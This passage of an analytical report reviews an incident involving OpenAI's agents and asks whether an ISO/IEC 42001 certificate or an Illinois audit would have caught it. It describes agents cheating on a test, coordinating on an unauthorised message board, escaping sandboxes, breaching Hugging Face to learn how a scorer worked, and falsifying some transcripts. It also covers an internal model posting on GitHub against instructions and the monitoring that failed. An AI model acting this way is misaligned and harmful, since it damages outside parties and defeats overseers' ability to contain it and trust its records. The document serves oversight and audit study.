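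### The warnings OpenAI received

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert still didn't understand the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
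| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and responders found that it had been compromised | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed known weaknesses and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the break-in the next day |

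OpenAI therefore had working alarms before the attack, and the on-call staff in June knew which test was responsible. But they had no clear rule that agents communicating without permission must be stopped. OpenAI has since begun writing rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a test.

OpenAI also had a more specialised safeguard, chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the tests in which the incident occurred. OpenAI says the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

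That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the judgement was made in hindsight, and OpenAI had tuned its monitoring, while reviewing past runs, to the kinds of behaviour it found in this incident. An alert would also have helped only if staff had responded differently from how they did on 27 June.

### What the certificate covered

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page states that the company has an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its "consumer and business AI products and models". The system applies to OpenAI as both a producer and a provider of AI. A badge on the page reads "ISO 42001 Certified", but the page doesn't name the certification body, give the certificate's date or reproduce its scope.

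OpenAI's other public pages don't supply the missing information. The public text of the *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, shows which products each audit covers but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

Efros, a website that tracks companies' certificates, found no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for OpenAI as of May 2026, but StackPosture, a similar site, recorded one on 10 June. Neither is a strong source, and a company can hold a certificate for some time before advertising it. If the dates are right, OpenAI announced the certificate at about the time its agents were first getting around their restrictions.

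Whether the certificate covered internal training and testing isn't public. There are two reasonable ways to read the scope:

- **The narrow reading** is that "consumer and business" describes both the products and the models. The research model was neither a product nor a planned one, so its tests would be outside the scope.
- **The broad reading** relies on the word "producer". ISO/IEC 42001 counts developers, testers and evaluators among AI producers, so a certificate that covers OpenAI as a producer of models should cover how it tests them.

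The narrow reading is harder to defend because GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, and OpenAI uses tests like ExploitGym to choose safeguards for the models it releases. A customer could reasonably assume that the certificate covered those tests. The certificate and the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls a company has chosen, would probably show whether it did.

### Another internal model that escaped its limits

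On 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, it also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes similar problems with another internal model. This model was built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had tested it before letting a limited number of staff use it, but the tests missed several kinds of failure.

In one case, staff asked the model to work on a public contest for training a small language model efficiently. They told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around its sandbox to do so. OpenAI removed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

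Much as in the lamp shop's case, the model had two instructions from different sources and no settled way to choose between them. Earlier models had received the same conflicting instructions but gave up when the sandbox stopped them, so nobody saw any harm. The conflict became dangerous only when OpenAI built a more persistent model. A company that tests for conflicts only once, on an older model, could easily miss the danger.

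OpenAI paused access to the model. The company wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious problem over the next several weeks.

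This is fairly good evidence for continuous monitoring, because OpenAI found the failures while few people were using the model. It is also evidence that testing before deployment can't find every conflict. However, OpenAI set the standard and graded the results itself. In one case it graded "low-severity", the model tried, without good reason, to enter other employees' computing environments. An outside auditor might have rated that case as more severe.

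### What OpenAI monitors now

By late August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. For models in the class of Astra, OpenAI's next model, the requirement covered any work with tools. The most serious alerts went to staff at any hour. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

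OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers of automated checks followed by a human response. By then, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, also lists monitoring of training and of the models its staff use. As described, this system meets the definition of continuous monitoring, because someone has to act on what the software finds.

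It would be easy to credit outside scrutiny with this change. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported in October that they had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. But the order of events suggests that the incident itself started the change:

1. On 19 and 20 July, OpenAI's own alert led it to the incident, and it began restricting its research systems.
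2. On 21 July, Rein and Kaufman, from METR and Redwood Research, began a three-week exercise. They examined the monitoring system as it stood that day. OpenAI was already making changes, which they didn't evaluate.
3. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to a separate METR investigation of the agents' behaviour.
4. On 26 August, OpenAI announced the new monitoring requirement.
5. On 22 October, METR published Rein and Kaufman's findings.

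Rein and Kaufman also gave OpenAI a private 61-page report, which may well have improved the design of the new system, but the public record doesn't show which changes came from it. They tested the old system, so their exercise can't confirm that the new one works.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The separate investigation is one of the best examples so far of a voluntary outside inquiry into an AI failure. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

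METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. The earlier calculation for METR's work at Anthropic assumed that a year of an evaluator's time costs $400,000. At that rate, 18 days of work on site would cost only about $29,000. An auditor who had to buy the same computing power would therefore have paid many times more for it than for those days of work.

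OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They edited the report's structure and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments.

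The investigators also disclose that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the disclosure suggests that removing the fee doesn't fully solve the problem with the auditee-pays model, because investigators who depend on invitations also have a reason to soften their criticism.

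According to The Decoder, METR has listed what a full investigation would need. The table compares that list with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

| What METR says a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
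| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found errors in the agents' analysis and couldn't rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them, although they saw no specific case of this.

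Even so, the investigators learned a good deal in six days. They started with about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps in this material, OpenAI gave them a much larger set, which let them establish how many agents took part and describe how the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to cheat on the test.

OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. A company that accepted only OpenAI's explanation might concentrate on hiding the answers and do nothing about the agents' attempts to learn about the scorer.

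The second difference matters more for monitoring. OpenAI reported that, as far as it had observed, none of the agents' attempts to falsify their records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, always in small experiments. The two statements may refer to different logs, but someone should find out whether they do, because auditors and monitoring software both depend on accurate records. The investigators couldn't do so in their report because they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

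The investigators were most limited in what they could ask about OpenAI itself. They couldn't assess whether its safeguards were effective, how it investigated the incident or whether its planned repairs were adequate. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, between 13 and 19 July, was also out of scope. The inquiry therefore explained the agents' conduct far better than OpenAI's. An investigator with legal powers, such as the NTSB after the Uber crash, could have examined why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

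### The certificate and the five questions

The most favourable argument for the certificate starts with the standard's rule that a company must look for similar problems when it finds an unmet requirement. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had already paused one persistent model for getting around its sandbox. A proper search for similar problems would have led to other persistent models in other sandboxes, including those in the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI could then have added the same kind of monitoring there.

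The certificate also concerns the organisational habits that were weakest in this case. One team noticed the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't understand its significance. A management system should make someone responsible for such a concern and provide a way to raise it with someone who can act on it.

The first of the five questions, about the certificate's scope, has no public answer. If the certificate covered only commercial products and models, an auditor would have had no reason to look at the research model.

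The standard also did not clearly require the missing check, because it lets an organisation decide what to monitor and how. OpenAI could have recorded a decision to monitor its staff's coding agents and rely on sandboxes for tests, and an auditor might have found that the decision met the standard. The duty to correct failures would have applied only if OpenAI had recognised the earlier escape as a breach of its own requirements.

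An audit would have had a better chance of catching this problem in time than the one at xAI, whose faulty update was live for only 16 hours. OpenAI's monitoring had long concentrated more on its staff's use of coding agents than on research, so an auditor who came months before the incident could have found the gap. This wouldn't have taken rare expertise. The auditor could have asked for a list of every place where OpenAI ran its most capable models with tools, then asked which of them had monitoring. The auditor wouldn't have needed to predict the attack, which few auditors would have done.

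If an auditor had recorded a formal nonconformity, OpenAI would have had to correct it to keep its certificate. But the standard leaves so much to the company that an auditor seems more likely to have only suggested extending its monitoring. OpenAI could have ignored that suggestion.

The certificate therefore probably wouldn't have prevented the incident. OpenAI apparently held one at the time, but this is only weak evidence, because the certificate may have been just a few weeks old and may not have covered the tests. If OpenAI published the certificate's scope, outsiders could at least tell whether the management system failed or never covered these tests.

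### If the Illinois audit had been in force

Illinois won't require its yearly audits until 2028. If the requirement had already been in force, it would have covered OpenAI, which is a large frontier developer. The audit examines how a developer manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. An auditor could therefore have examined OpenAI's controls on its research models, even though the damage at Hugging Face was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

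The criterion is less promising, because the auditor would mostly have compared OpenAI's conduct with its own promises. Before the incident, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its risk processes to models the company had released and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. An auditor would struggle to find a breach, because OpenAI could have monitored one internal model, left out another and still kept its promise. The Illinois law sets no minimum standard for internal use, so OpenAI might have been able to keep the "in some cases" wording.

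OpenAI could also have argued that testing a prototype isn't "internal use". Only a small number of its staff used the research model. But the agents did their damage during a test, so a law that covers internal use but not testing wouldn't apply to this kind of incident.

OpenAI's promises about incidents were more specific. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes an incident response plan under which the company's teams assess the cause, scope and impact of a safety incident and contain it. An auditor could have picked some past alerts and asked for these assessments. For the alert of 27 June, the auditor would have found that staff identified the test and let it continue.

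That might still not have counted as a breach. OpenAI has since acknowledged that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and it is adding a procedure for such cases to its plan. In June, staff could have treated the alert as an ordinary security matter outside the safety plan. For this finding to make a difference, an auditor would also have needed to arrive in the two weeks between the alert and the attack.

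The strongest argument for the Illinois audit is that it requires an assessment of internal controls. A thorough auditor would have asked which internal models could use tools without monitoring, regardless of what the framework promised, and would have recorded the lack of monitoring in a signed report. OpenAI could have redacted the details before publication, but its senior managers would have known that an outsider had documented the problem.

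The best argument against it is that OpenAI could then have legally ignored the auditor's recommendation. Before July, OpenAI might reasonably have believed that its sandbox was strong enough, and extending the monitoring would have taken money and staff time from other work. OpenAI accepted costly delays to its research to make similar changes after the incident, but by then it had seen what the agents could do.

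On balance, the Illinois audit would have been more likely than the certificate to reveal the gap, because the law directs auditors to examine internal use and internal controls. It is much less certain whether the audit would have changed OpenAI's behaviour in time.

A review after the July outage would have been better timed than either. OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal service, took about two days to rebuild, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a review after any serious incident. If OpenAI had needed an independent reviewer's approval before restarting, the reviewer could have asked why the agents had attacked the service, as well as how. The agents' written reasoning showed why, but OpenAI's monitoring software wasn't reading it.
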